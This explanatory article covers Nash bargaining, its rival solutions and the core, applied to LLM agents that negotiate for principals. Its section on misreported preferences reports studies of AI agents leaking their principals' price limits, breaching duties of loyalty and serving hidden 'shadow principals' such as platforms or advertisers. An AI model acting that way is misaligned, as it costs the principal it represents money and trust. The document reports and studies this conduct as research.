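# Bargaining between agents that each represent one principal: the Nash solution, the core and the problem of misreported preferences

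## What changes when agents bargain on behalf of principals?

Bargaining takes place when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale but want different prices. Economists had studied such cases since Cournot in the nineteenth century. Nash (1950) gave the problem its modern mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem*, where he asked how much each of two rational people should expect to gain from the chance to bargain. His examples were a monopolist facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and an employer facing a union.

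In two of those three examples, the negotiators are usually delegates. States send diplomats, firms send purchasing managers, and some people now use software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The person or body whose interests are at stake is the principal, and the delegate, human or artificial, is the agent. When each agent acts for exactly one principal, a conflict between two principals becomes a conflict between two agents whose moves bind their principals. As *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, an authorised agent's offers, concessions and acceptances directly fix the terms of the contract, so whether the agent advances its principal's interests matters much more than whether it bargains like a human.

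Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what parties can achieve through binding agreements, has two main standards for what they should agree on. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The core is the set of outcomes from which no group of parties could make all its members better off by acting alone. Both assume that the numbers expressing how much each party values each outcome are fixed and true. This assumption is harder to accept when an agent bargains for a principal, because what the principal wants, what her agent aims for and the values reported to the other side can all differ.

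### The bargaining problem

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, builds a bargaining problem from an invented case in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union while it is joining. The analyst first lists every possible agreement, here every tariff rate from zero to 100 per cent. She then determines that, if the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Next she gives each side a payoff function, which assigns a number to every agreement and to failure. Finally she drops the tariffs and keeps only the numbers. The pairs of payoffs that the parties could reach by agreement make up the feasible set, and the pair that follows from failure is the disagreement point.

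An agreement needs everybody's consent, but any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. A sensible agreement must therefore be individually rational, which means that it gives each party at least as much as disagreement would. It should also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other feasible outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. These two conditions can still leave many outcomes possible. In the accession case, Kıbrıs assumes that both sides prefer joining at any tariff to not joining at all, so every tariff rate meets both conditions and the two sides still have to agree on one.

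Because the model leaves out the tariffs themselves, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same solution, however different they are in substance. Kıbrıs records this as a standing criticism of the theory. It also matters in practice to anyone who bargains through a delegate, because if the payoff numbers are wrong, nothing else in the model can be used to correct them.

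### What the numbers measure

The numbers are utilities in a sense that Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. These utilities represent how a person ranks gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. In Nash's example, a Mr Smith may get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. To measure his utility for the Buick, we can set "no car" at 0 and the Cadillac at 1. If he finds a guaranteed Buick exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the Cadillac and a 30 per cent chance of no car, the Buick has utility 0.7.

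The procedure works if Smith's preferences are orderly. He must be able to compare any two prospects, and if he prefers A to B and B to C he must prefer A to C. Some gamble between A and C must be just as good to him as B, and swapping one prize in a gamble for an equally good one must leave him indifferent. Given these assumptions, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

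u[pA + (1 − p)B] = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If u represents Smith's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A scale that runs from 20 for no car to 120 for the Cadillac puts the Buick at 90 and ranks every gamble as before. Nash chooses b so that each party's utility is zero at disagreement, which makes utilities measure gains from the deal. Because a can still be any positive number, "the buyer gains more utility than the seller" has no meaning in this theory, and rescaling one party's utilities should not change the solution.

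Gambles also add outcomes to the feasible set. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each person's expected utility is then the average of their utilities from the two outings. On a graph of the couple's utilities, the coin toss lies on the straight line between the two certain outcomes. This is why Nash and most later theorists assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes.

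### A software arbiter

A recent piece of software puts all of this into a few lines of code. Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, described it in September 2026 in Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026). LLM agents for a buyer and for several travel sites may talk to each other freely, but any price they mention is only informational. To trade, the buyer's side creates a mandate that nobody can alter afterwards, with the product she wants and a private ceiling, B. The seller's side submits a sealed bid with the lowest price it will take, its floor, S. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, then applies a fixed rule:

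- The upper limit U is the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's catalogue price.
- If S is above U, the arbiter returns "no agreement".
- Otherwise the price is the midpoint, (U + S) / 2, rounded down to the cent.

The buyer still has to approve the offer before any money moves.

Hodjat's worked example is a holiday package with a catalogue price of $1,050, a buyer's ceiling of $1,000 and a seller's floor of $910. The ceiling is below the catalogue price, so U is $1,000 and the arbiter sets the price at the midpoint, $955. Capping U at the catalogue price protects a buyer who would pay more than that. If the buyer's ceiling were $1,200, U would be $1,050 and the price would be $980. Without the cap, the price would be $1,055, which is more than the catalogue price.

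The buyer's utility is her ceiling minus the price, and the seller's utility is the price minus the seller's floor. Both utilities are linear in money, so both parties are risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average price a gamble would give them. The disagreement point is zero for both, and the feasible set consists of the ways to divide $90. Any price from $910 to $1,000 is individually rational and Pareto efficient. If the parties have equal weight, the Nash solution is the midpoint, which gives each side $45.

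The seller's agents never receive the buyer's ceiling, and the buyer's agents never receive the seller's bid. But both sides learn the price, which Hodjat warns can leak information. In fact, a buyer who stated a ceiling of $1,000 and sees a price of $955 can double the price and subtract her ceiling to get the seller's bid of $910, give or take a cent of rounding. In Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), Hodjat presented a hotel-booking version of the arbiter that restricts repeated negotiations over identical bookings. This prevents an agent from finding the seller's limit by repeatedly varying its offer, but not from working it out from a single price.

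### Private information

Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". The arbiter exists because real buyers and sellers do not. Each holds private information, something relevant to the deal that only that party knows, and each can misstate it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. The messages may carry a person's true willingness to pay or a pretended one. The arbiter is a small mechanism of this kind, and pretending can pay. Suppose that the buyer's true ceiling is $1,000 and the seller states $910:

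- A buyer who states $920 pays $915, and gains $85 where honesty would have earned her $45.
- A buyer who states $900 loses the deal, although there was $90 to share.

Hodjat acknowledges that Nash bargaining does not guarantee truthful bids and that the system has no safeguard against parties who benefit from misreporting their limits.

Game theorists have two standard ways to predict what people will do under such a rule. The first is to look for a dominant strategy, one that is a party's best choice whatever the others do. Honesty is not dominant under the midpoint rule, as the $920 bid shows. If the buyer knew the floor, she would do best to state exactly $910. Because she doesn't, stating a lower ceiling gets her a better price if there is a deal but raises the risk of no deal, and how low she should go depends on how she expects the seller to bid. The seller faces the same calculation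 in reverse. The second way, usual in situations like this, is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which each is a best response to the others. This is a different idea from the Nash solution, which picks out an agreement for the parties to make together. An equilibrium describes what they do when each chooses separately.

### Three utility functions where the theory has one

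In an example from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a coast road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they could commit to a coin toss over which one takes the motorway, each could expect 4.

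That is a failure of cooperation, and it happens even if both cars want exactly what their passengers want. If a passenger prefers the scenic coast road but her car prioritizes speed, that is a failure of control. Sourbut and colleagues therefore describe delegation as two games with the same moves but separate utility functions for the agents and the principals. They find that good control is not enough by itself. In some games, the principals' losses can be arbitrarily large at the only Nash equilibrium, even though every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly.

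A mechanism such as the arbiter brings in one more function, because it works on whatever the parties submit. For each party there are then three things to keep apart:

- **True utility** represents the principal's own preferences, including those over gambles.
- **The agent's goal** is the utility function that the agent in fact pursues.
- **Reported utility** is the function, or just the limit, that reaches the bargaining rule or the other side.

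In Nash's paper one function does all three jobs.

Sometimes a principal deliberately gives her agent a goal that differs from her true utility. A seller who would accept $910 might appoint an agent that really will refuse anything below $940. If the buyer states $1,000, the arbiter sets a price of $970. A seller who merely lied and bid $940 would get the same price, so nobody could tell from a single deal whether the seller had lied or had given her agent a tougher goal. But if the buyer's ceiling turns out to be $930, the lying seller can try a lower bid where the rules allow one, while the agent will still refuse anything below $940. Some theories assume this separation from the start. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that in the framework of Oesterheld and colleagues, the principals' preferences typically bear no relation to the utility functions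 on which their representatives act.

The same gap can also arise against the principal's will. Economists distinguish hidden information, where an agent misrepresents itself to get better terms from the principal, from moral hazard, where the principal cannot observe what the agent does after delegating to it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both ideas to AI. A principal has at least a rough idea of what might tempt a human agent, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) concludes that we cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising, because the reward that developers specify in training is like a contract, which can never cover every case. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) adds that an agent may also serve "shadow principals" such as its developer, a platform or an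 advertiser. A shopping assistant that earns commission from one travel site would be an example.

Reported utility can be inaccurate even when nobody lies or is disloyal. A buyer may type $1,000 because it is a round number, when she would have paid $1,040 for a room with free cancellation. Hodjat concedes that the midpoint calculation reduces preferences to price and may miss timing, quality, cancellation terms and risk. This is a failure of elicitation, because nobody asked the buyer the questions that would have revealed her true utility.

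Researchers can now measure, at least in simulation, how often AI agents fail their principals. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 1,435 scenarios such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. Liu judged them by the standard of agency law, which requires an agent, among other things, to be loyal, stay within its authority and keep its principal's confidences. Depending on the model, the agents revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes, and 48 per cent of all agreements involved a breach of at least one duty. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu had a simple rule-based agent play the scenarios with and without one sentence stating its limit. Adding the sentence reduced the agent's share of the available surplus from 0.70 to zero.

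The zero is partly a result of the design, because Liu's scripted counterparty offers exactly the disclosed limit and never moves from it. He describes this as deliberately harsher than today's LLM counterparties, many of which fail to exploit a limit they know. An agent that reveals a limit may have the right goal and pursue it badly, so the breach rates don't show that the models were pursuing somebody else's interests. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish such failures of capability from failures of alignment, though the principal loses the money in both cases.

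Cognizant's arbiter does not let either side's LLM fill in the mandate or the bid, partly because Hodjat expects language models to be too kind to each other. This stops a careless or disloyal agent from changing the figures in a binding offer, but a buyer whose true ceiling is $1,000 can still enter $920 herself.

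## What does the Nash bargaining solution choose, and why?

Cognizant's arbiter splits the difference, which matches the Nash solution only because both parties' utilities are linear in money. If one party dislikes gambles, the Nash solution moves away from the middle. Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. A's utility is the number of dollars A gets. B's utility is the square root of the dollars B gets, so $25 is worth 5 to B and $100 is worth 10. B is therefore risk-averse and values a coin toss between $100 and nothing the same as a guaranteed $25, while A values it the same as a guaranteed $50. Both report their utilities truthfully.

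If A gets x dollars, B gets 100 − x. Disagreement gives both zero utility, so the product of their gains is x · √(100 − x):

| A gets | B gets | A's gain in utility | B's gain in utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $50.00 | 50.00 | 7.07 | 353.6 |
| $60.00 | $40.00 | 60.00 | 6.32 | 379.5 |
| $66.67 | $33.33 | 66.67 | 5.77 | 384.9 |
| $70.00 | $30.00 | 70.00 | 5.48 | 383.4 |
| $80.00 | $20.00 | 80.00 | 4.47 | 357.8 |

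The product is largest when x = 2(100 − x), which gives A $66.67 and B $33.33. Kıbrıs finds the same proportions in the tariff negotiation, where the tariff the candidate country wins falls from a half to a third when its utility changes from linear to a square root.

Nash justified maximising the product by starting from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. He then proved that maximising the product is the only rule that meets them all.

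### The four axioms

Let F be the feasible set, d the disagreement point, and R(F, d) the pair of utilities that a bargaining rule picks. The conditions, or axioms, are:

1. Efficiency: R(F, d) is Pareto efficient.
2. Symmetry: if d gives both parties the same utility, and F contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then R(F, d) gives both the same utility.
3. Independence of units: if we rescale one party's utility from u to αu + β, with α positive, that party's solution utility changes in the same way, and the actual agreement stays the same.
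4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if G is a smaller feasible set inside F, with the same d, and R(F, d) is still in G, then R(G, d) = R(F, d).

Symmetry expresses Nash's assumption that the two are equally skilled at bargaining. The third axiom follows from the way we measure utility, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary. We can't just add the utilities for the same reason. The sum x + √(100 − x) is largest when A gets $99.75, but if we count A's money in hundreds of dollars, the sum is largest when A gets nothing. The same change divides every product in the table by 100, so the product is still largest at the same split.

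Nash defended the fourth axiom with a thought experiment. Suppose that A and B would settle on $66.67 if every division were open to them. They should then be willing to promise in advance to rule out, say, any division that gives A more than $80. The promise only removes outcomes that they wouldn't have chosen, so it shouldn't affect the result.

How convincing the axioms are depends on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes predicting what bargainers will do, which is what Nash intended, from recommending an agreement, as an arbitrator would. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow Nash in treating the theory as a prediction, and say that on this reading it has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be.

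### The proof

The product rule satisfies the axioms. A point that maximises the product is efficient, because raising one gain without lowering the other would raise the product. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same constant, so it doesn't change which point is the maximum, and neither does removing other points. There is only one maximum because F is convex. If two different points tied for the highest product, the point halfway between them would also be in F and would have a higher one. In a symmetric problem, the maximum must be its own mirror image, so it gives both parties the same gain.

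The harder part is to show that no other rule will do. Take any rule R that satisfies all four axioms.

We first rescale the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1), which the third axiom allows. In the $100 example, this means dividing A's utility by 66.67 and B's by 5.77.

No feasible point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, (1 + s, 1 + t), with s + t above zero. Since F is convex, it would also contain the points on the straight line from (1, 1) to that point. A small step ε along this line gives the product

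(1 + εs)(1 + εt) = 1 + ε(s + t) + ε²st

and for small enough ε this is more than 1, although 1 was supposed to be the maximum. The $100 example behaves as it should. On the new scales an equal split is worth 0.75 to A and 1.22 to B, which makes 1.97.

Next, we enclose F in a larger set G that is symmetric between the two parties and has the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its upper edge. Nash used a big square with one side on that line. Symmetry requires R(G, d) to give both parties the same utility, and efficiency requires it to be on the line, so R(G, d) is (1, 1).

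F lies inside G and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom R(F, d) is also (1, 1), the point with the largest product. Undoing the rescaling gives the result for the original problem.

Without the symmetry axiom, the remaining axioms allow a family of rules. Each maximises a weighted product, (gain of A)^p · (gain of B)^(1−p), where p is a number between 0 and 1 that many economists call A's bargaining power. If both parties are risk-neutral and divide $100, A gets 100p dollars.

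### Why the more risk-averse party gets less

If A and B are about to agree on $50 each, either could hold out for one more dollar at some risk of losing the deal. A would accept a risk of up to about 2 per cent, because a 98 per cent chance of $51 is worth about as much to A as a certain $50. B would accept only about 1 per cent, because the extra dollar adds proportionally less to B's utility, all of which B would lose if the deal broke down. A can therefore push harder for a larger share. If A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33, each would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent for another dollar, so neither has this advantage.

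Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 the general result that replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one gives the opponent more. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem and find that only aversion to gambles that might end in breakdown, or something nearly as bad, weakens a bargainer. They show that someone can be more averse than a rival to every other gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent.

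The result also assumes that an agreement cannot leave a party worse off than no deal. Some agreements might, such as an uncertain joint venture. Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a more risk-averse party can then get better terms, because the other side has to compensate that party for the risk.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, ask why B's dislike of gambles should matter when B receives a certain $33.33. Nash's axioms include no probability that the talks will fail, so they leave out the usual explanation, which is that B fears failure. Volij and Winter redo the analysis with Menahem Yaari's theory of choice under risk, in which a person can dislike risk even though each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If both parties are risk-averse in that sense, changing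 either one's risk aversion does not affect the Nash division. The $66.67 therefore depends on expected-utility theory as well as on the four axioms.

### The disputed axiom and its rivals

Critics have mostly objected to the fourth axiom. Suppose both parties are risk-neutral, so the Nash solution gives each $50, and a new regulation then caps A's share at $50. The solution doesn't change, because $50 each is still possible. But A now gets the most A could get, while B gets only half of B's maximum. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, reports the objection that options nobody chooses can still matter strategically. The axiom treats two people with opposed interests rather like a single person choosing from a menu. Vartiainen finds the axiom most suitable when an arbitrator proposes the solution.

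Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the other three axioms and replaced this one. Their solution looks at the most that each party could get without leaving the other worse off than at disagreement. It then gives both the same fraction of that best gain, and makes the fraction as large as possible. In the capped problem A gets $33.33 and B $66.67, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. In the original $100 example the best possible utilities are 100 for A and 10 for B, so the solution requires

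x/100 = √(100 − x)/10

which gives A about $61.80 and B $38.20. Risk aversion still costs B money, but less than under the Nash solution.

Their replacement axiom is individual monotonicity: if new possibilities appear and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same, you should not lose. The Nash solution breaks this rule. Suppose two partners can choose among deals worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75) to them, or any lottery over these, and each gets zero if they don't agree. The Nash solution picks (75, 75). If a deal worth (100, 70) then becomes available, the Nash solution switches to it because the product of the partners' gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second partner loses 5 even though every earlier deal is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each partner 75 before the new deal and about 77 after it, through a lottery between the new deal and (0,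 100).

Their proof works in the opposite direction from Nash's. It rescales both parties' best outcomes to 1 and starts from a small symmetric set inside F, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and the proposed solution. By symmetry and efficiency, the proposed solution must be chosen from this set. The proof then expands the set to F while the best outcomes stay at 1, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Since the proposed solution is efficient in F, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution does not change.

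The egalitarian solution, which Kalai studied in 1977, gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. It satisfies the strongest monotonicity condition, which is that neither party loses when the feasible set grows. But in some problems one party could gain more without reducing the other's gain, and the solution also violates independence of units. With the utilities as stated, it gives A $9.51 and B $90.49. If we measure A's utility in hundreds of dollars and leave B's alone, A gets $99.02. Kıbrıs scales both utilities from 0 to 1, and on those scales the egalitarian solution gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. An arbiter who uses the egalitarian solution must therefore be able to say that one unit of A's utility is worth as much as one unit of B's, a comparison that Nash's theory does not require.

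But independence of units has its own critics. Volij and Winter imagine two people bargaining over 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to whoever gets it. If the chips become worth two cents to the second person and utilities are linear in money, that person's utilities double. The axiom then requires the same division of chips as before. But the stakes have changed, not just the units, and the original argument for the axiom doesn't cover a change in stakes.

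The Nash solution can also be derived without the fourth axiom. Vartiainen describes a 1988 result by Terje Lensberg that replaces this axiom with continuity and a consistency condition, and also requires that the parties' names make no difference. The consistency condition is that when all but two parties leave with their agreed shares, those two should still want to divide what remains in the same way. Someone who rejects the fourth axiom may therefore still have a reason to accept the Nash solution.

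### Offers and counter-offers

The axioms don't describe how people haggle. Binmore and colleagues describe the "Nash program", the attempt to support solutions like this one by modelling haggling as a game in which each party acts in its own interest. The best-known model is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses it. If B refuses, B makes the next proposal, and the two can keep alternating without limit. In Rubinstein's original version, delay makes any agreement worth less. In another version, each refusal might end the talks.

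The right kind of equilibrium for this game is subgame-perfect, meaning that it doesn't depend on empty threats. If B says "$60 or nothing", A need not believe it unless B would refuse a lower offer once A made it.

We can work it out for the $100 example. Suppose that each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that both get nothing. Let a be A's share when A proposes, and b be A's share when B proposes. Each side offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as refusing:

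- b = 0.9 · a
- √(100 − a) = 0.9 · √(100 − b)

The solution is a = $70.11 and b = $63.10. The first offer is accepted at once, and whoever makes it has an advantage. If the risk falls to 1 per cent, the two figures become $67.00 and $66.33. As the risk goes to zero, both converge on $66.67, the Nash solution.

The two conditions together imply that both proposals have the same Nash product. One proposal gives A more than the Nash solution does and the other gives A less, so as the gap between them closes, both converge to the Nash solution, where the product is largest.

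Shortening the delay has the same effect, because impatience enters the equations where the risk did. If one side is more patient, the limit is a weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight inversely proportional to its discount rate. For example, if both parties are risk-neutral and A discounts at 5 per cent a year and B at 10 per cent, A gets two thirds.

This support depends on details of the game. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two very patient players must split a dollar in whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium. If delay costs each player a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, the player with the lower cost can take everything. With three players who take turns and must all agree, any division can again be an equilibrium unless we restrict their strategies.

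### What counts as disagreement

In the examples so far, both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. In real negotiations, it is often unclear what failing to agree would mean. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that this depends on why the parties want to settle. If they fear a breakdown, the utilities should describe their attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what they would get after a breakdown. If they are impatient, the utilities should describe how they trade money against time, and the disagreement point is what they get while the talks continue.

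An alternative that a party can take only by walking out is different again. Suppose that B has another offer worth $20 and A has none:

- If some outside event might end the talks and leave B with the $20, the Nash solution measures B's gain from √20. B then gets $55.56 of the $100.
- If the talks end only when B chooses to leave, the $20 makes no difference (assuming equal patience and the same utilities over time). B can get $33.33 by staying, so a threat to leave for $20 isn't credible.
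- If B could leave for $40, the threat would be credible. B would get $40 and A $60.

So the same $20 can be worth over $22 to B or nothing. In a strike, the relevant figures are what each side receives while the strike lasts, but economists have often used what each could get by ending the relationship. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* similarly criticizes legal scholars, who often assume an equal split of the joint benefit even when the parties have alternatives elsewhere.

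### Threats

The parties can also choose the disagreement point, as Nash (1953) showed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. He began with a simpler game in which both sides make one final demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. Every efficient division is an equilibrium of this game. To narrow these down, Nash made the parties slightly unsure how much there is to share, so that asking for more carries a small risk of asking for too much. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which agreement is possible converge on the Nash solution.

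He then added an earlier stage, in which each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats fix the disagreement point, and the demands follow. Take two risk-neutral parties with $100 to share. The Nash solution gives A

50 + (d_A − d_B)/2

where d_A and d_B are the disagreement payoffs. What helps A is a threat that would hurt B more than it hurts A. Say that A can commit to a lawsuit that would cost A $10 and B $30. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −30), and A's share rises to $60. If B can commit to a countersuit that would cost B $5 and A $25, the disagreement point becomes (−35, −35) and they are back to $50 each. Nobody sues in either case, because they reach an agreement.

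Nash proved that this game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. But the threats must be binding. Once talks failed, A would have no reason to spend $10 on a lawsuit, so the threat is worthless if B knows that A could back out. Thomas Schelling's work on conflict gave many examples of how hard it is to make such commitments.

### What an arbiter would need to know

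To apply the Nash solution to a real dispute, an arbiter would need:

- every agreement that the parties could reach, including lotteries between agreements;
- each party's utility for each of those agreements, measured by gambles;
- what each party would get if the talks dragged on or broke down, what each could get by walking out, and which of these gives them a reason to settle;
- any threats that the parties can bind themselves to carry out;
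- the weights, if the parties are not equally patient or equally powerful.

For the second item, the arbiter could proceed as in the Buick example. B would truthfully say that a guaranteed $36 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of $100 and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. From enough answers like this, the arbiter could work out B's utility function.

To check a proposed division, the arbiter only needs to know by what percentage one more dollar would raise each party's gain in utility. At $66.67 and $33.33, this figure is 1.5 per cent for both parties, so the product of their gains is at its maximum.

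Cognizant's midpoint rule assumes linear utility and equal weight. Those assumptions would give A and B $50 each, and B would get the same amount from a Nash arbiter by claiming to be risk-neutral.

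## What does the core add when three or more principals are involved?

Vartiainen shows that with more than two parties, the axioms of the Nash solution still select the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains. Two parties can only agree or fail to agree, but when there are three, two of them can also make a deal without the third. Unlike the product, the core takes account of what those two could get on their own.

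Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements II* (2006) start with what each group of parties could achieve by itself. This list is called a coalitional game, and each group is a coalition, including a single party and the full group. In the simplest version, the parties can transfer money freely and each values it at face value, so one number, v(S), describes what coalition S can earn without the others. A coalition blocks a proposed division if v(S) is more than the total its members would receive, because it could leave and pay every member more. The core is the set of divisions of the full group's earnings that no coalition blocks. The theory assumes that everyone knows v(S) for every coalition, though a real party might overstate what it could earn with somebody else.

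With only two parties, each can block any division that gives it less than it would get without a deal, and together they can block any that wastes money. The core is therefore every outcome that is both individually rational and Pareto efficient, and it gives no way to choose among them. In Cognizant's holiday sale, the core contains every price from the seller's floor to the buyer's ceiling.

### Three firms and $120

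Suppose three firms, each with its own agent, can earn $120 from a joint project. Firms 1 and 2 could earn $100 without firm 3, firms 1 and 3 could earn $80, and firms 2 and 3 could earn $40. A firm on its own earns nothing. If all three are risk-neutral, the Nash solution gives them $40 each. Firms 1 and 2 could leave and take $50 each, so they block this division.

To keep firms 1 and 2 from leaving, the agents must give them at least $100 together, which leaves at most $20 for firm 3. By the same reasoning, firm 2 can get at most $40 and firm 1 at most $80. Each limit is the amount by which the total would fall if that firm dropped out.

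| Pair | Could earn alone | Gets under 40, 40, 40 | Gets under 60, 40, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| 1 and 3 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 2 and 3 | $40 | $80 | $60 |

The limits add up to $140 and there is $120 to share, so many divisions satisfy all three limits. On a graph, these divisions form a triangle with corners at (80, 40, 0), (80, 20, 20) and (60, 40, 20). Firm 1 gets at least $60 anywhere in the core, because the other two can earn much less without it. The core doesn't determine firm 3's share, which can be anything from nothing to $20.

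### When is there a core at all?

If firms 2 and 3 could earn $70 together instead of $40, firm 1's limit would fall to $50, and the three limits would add up to only $110. Any division of the $120 would then give at least one firm more than its limit, so the core would be empty.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found the general condition in the 1960s. Give each coalition smaller than the full group a weight between 0 and 1, so that for every party the weights on the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. We can think of the weights as shares of working time. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights,

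v(N) ≥ the sum of weight × v(S) over all the smaller coalitions

where N is the full group. In our example, each pair can work half the time, which keeps every firm fully occupied. The pairs then earn (100 + 80 + 40)/2 = $110, which is less than $120. With three parties, the only other cases to check are a pair working full time beside a single firm, which earns at most $100, and three single firms, which earn nothing. The core is therefore non-empty. With the $70 figure, the pairs earn (100 + 80 + 70)/2 = $125 and the condition fails.

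The condition is necessary because each pair in a core division gets at least what it could earn alone. Adding up the three requirements counts every firm twice, so twice the total must be at least $220. Sufficiency is harder to prove. Ray's proof shows that if a game has an empty core, a plane separates slightly enlarged versions of it from all the games with a non-empty core. The plane's coefficients then give a set of weights that violates the condition.

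The condition requires more than gains from working together. Even with the $70 figure, no two coalitions lose money by merging, and the full group earns more than any other arrangement.

### What agents can do when the core is empty

Suppose each principal tells her agent to hold out for a deal that no group would want to leave. If the core is empty, no such deal exists, so the agents can't carry out this instruction, however skilled or honest they are. With the $70 figure, they might start from $60, $40 and $20. Firms 2 and 3 leave and take $45 and $25. Firm 1 now has nothing, so it offers firm 2 $50 out of the $100 they can earn together. Firm 3 then offers firm 1 $55 out of $80, firm 2 offers firm 3 $30 out of $70, and firm 1 can win firm 2 back with $45. The offers can continue indefinitely because, whatever the split, some group can do better by leaving.

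Ray objects that there must still be some outcome, and the core doesn't predict which. The agents would need something else to end the bargaining, such as a deadline, a binding signature or a charge for leaving.

The least core gives the smallest charge for leaving that would make a deal stable. A coalition's excess is the amount by which what it could get on its own exceeds its members' combined shares. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest excess as small as possible. If each pair had to pay e dollars to leave, the limits in the $70 version would rise to 50 + e, 40 + e and 20 + e. They add up to $120 when e is $3.33, and the division is then $53.33, $43.33 and $23.33. Without a charge, each pair could gain $3.33 by leaving, so a charge of at least that much makes the deal stable.

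Sometimes the least core contains several divisions. Suppose that firms 1 and 2 could earn $100 without firm 3, and no other coalition of one or two firms could earn anything. The least core gives firm 3 $10 but does not determine how the other two share the remaining $110. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1969, selects one of these divisions by making the second-largest excess as small as possible, then the third-largest, and so on. Here it gives firms 1 and 2 $55 each.

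When the core is non-empty, the nucleolus lies inside it. In the original example it is $73.33, $33.33 and $13.33, which gives each pair $6.67 more than it could earn by leaving. This margin is useful if the estimates of what each pair could earn might be slightly wrong. If firms 1 and 2 could earn $101, they would block a division of $60, $40 and $20, but they would accept the nucleolus.

### The coalitional Nash solution

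*The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) combines the two standards by choosing the point in the core with the largest product of payoffs. In the original example, this point gives firms 1, 2 and 3 $60, $40 and $20, with a product of 48,000, compared with about 32,600 for the nucleolus. Moving a dollar from firm 1 to either of the others would raise the product, but firms 2 and 3 already receive the most the core allows them.

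Because the solution must lie in the core, the amount a coalition could earn by itself affects the solution only if the coalition would otherwise leave. Firms 2 and 3 get $60 between them. The solution is the same whether they could earn $0, $40 or $60 by themselves, but if they could earn more than $60, the core would be empty. Each of the other two pairs gets exactly what it could earn by itself, so those amounts do affect the solution. If firms 1 and 2 could earn only $90 together, the solution would become $50, $40 and $30.

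Like a coalition's threat, a single party's outside offer acts as a limit on the agreement when the party can take it only by walking out. A disagreement payoff is instead subtracted in the Nash solution. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give axioms that lead to a solution with both features, in which individual disagreement payoffs are subtracted and coalitions' threats are limits. They adapt Nash's axioms to several parties and add a mild continuity condition and one new requirement, the expansion axiom.

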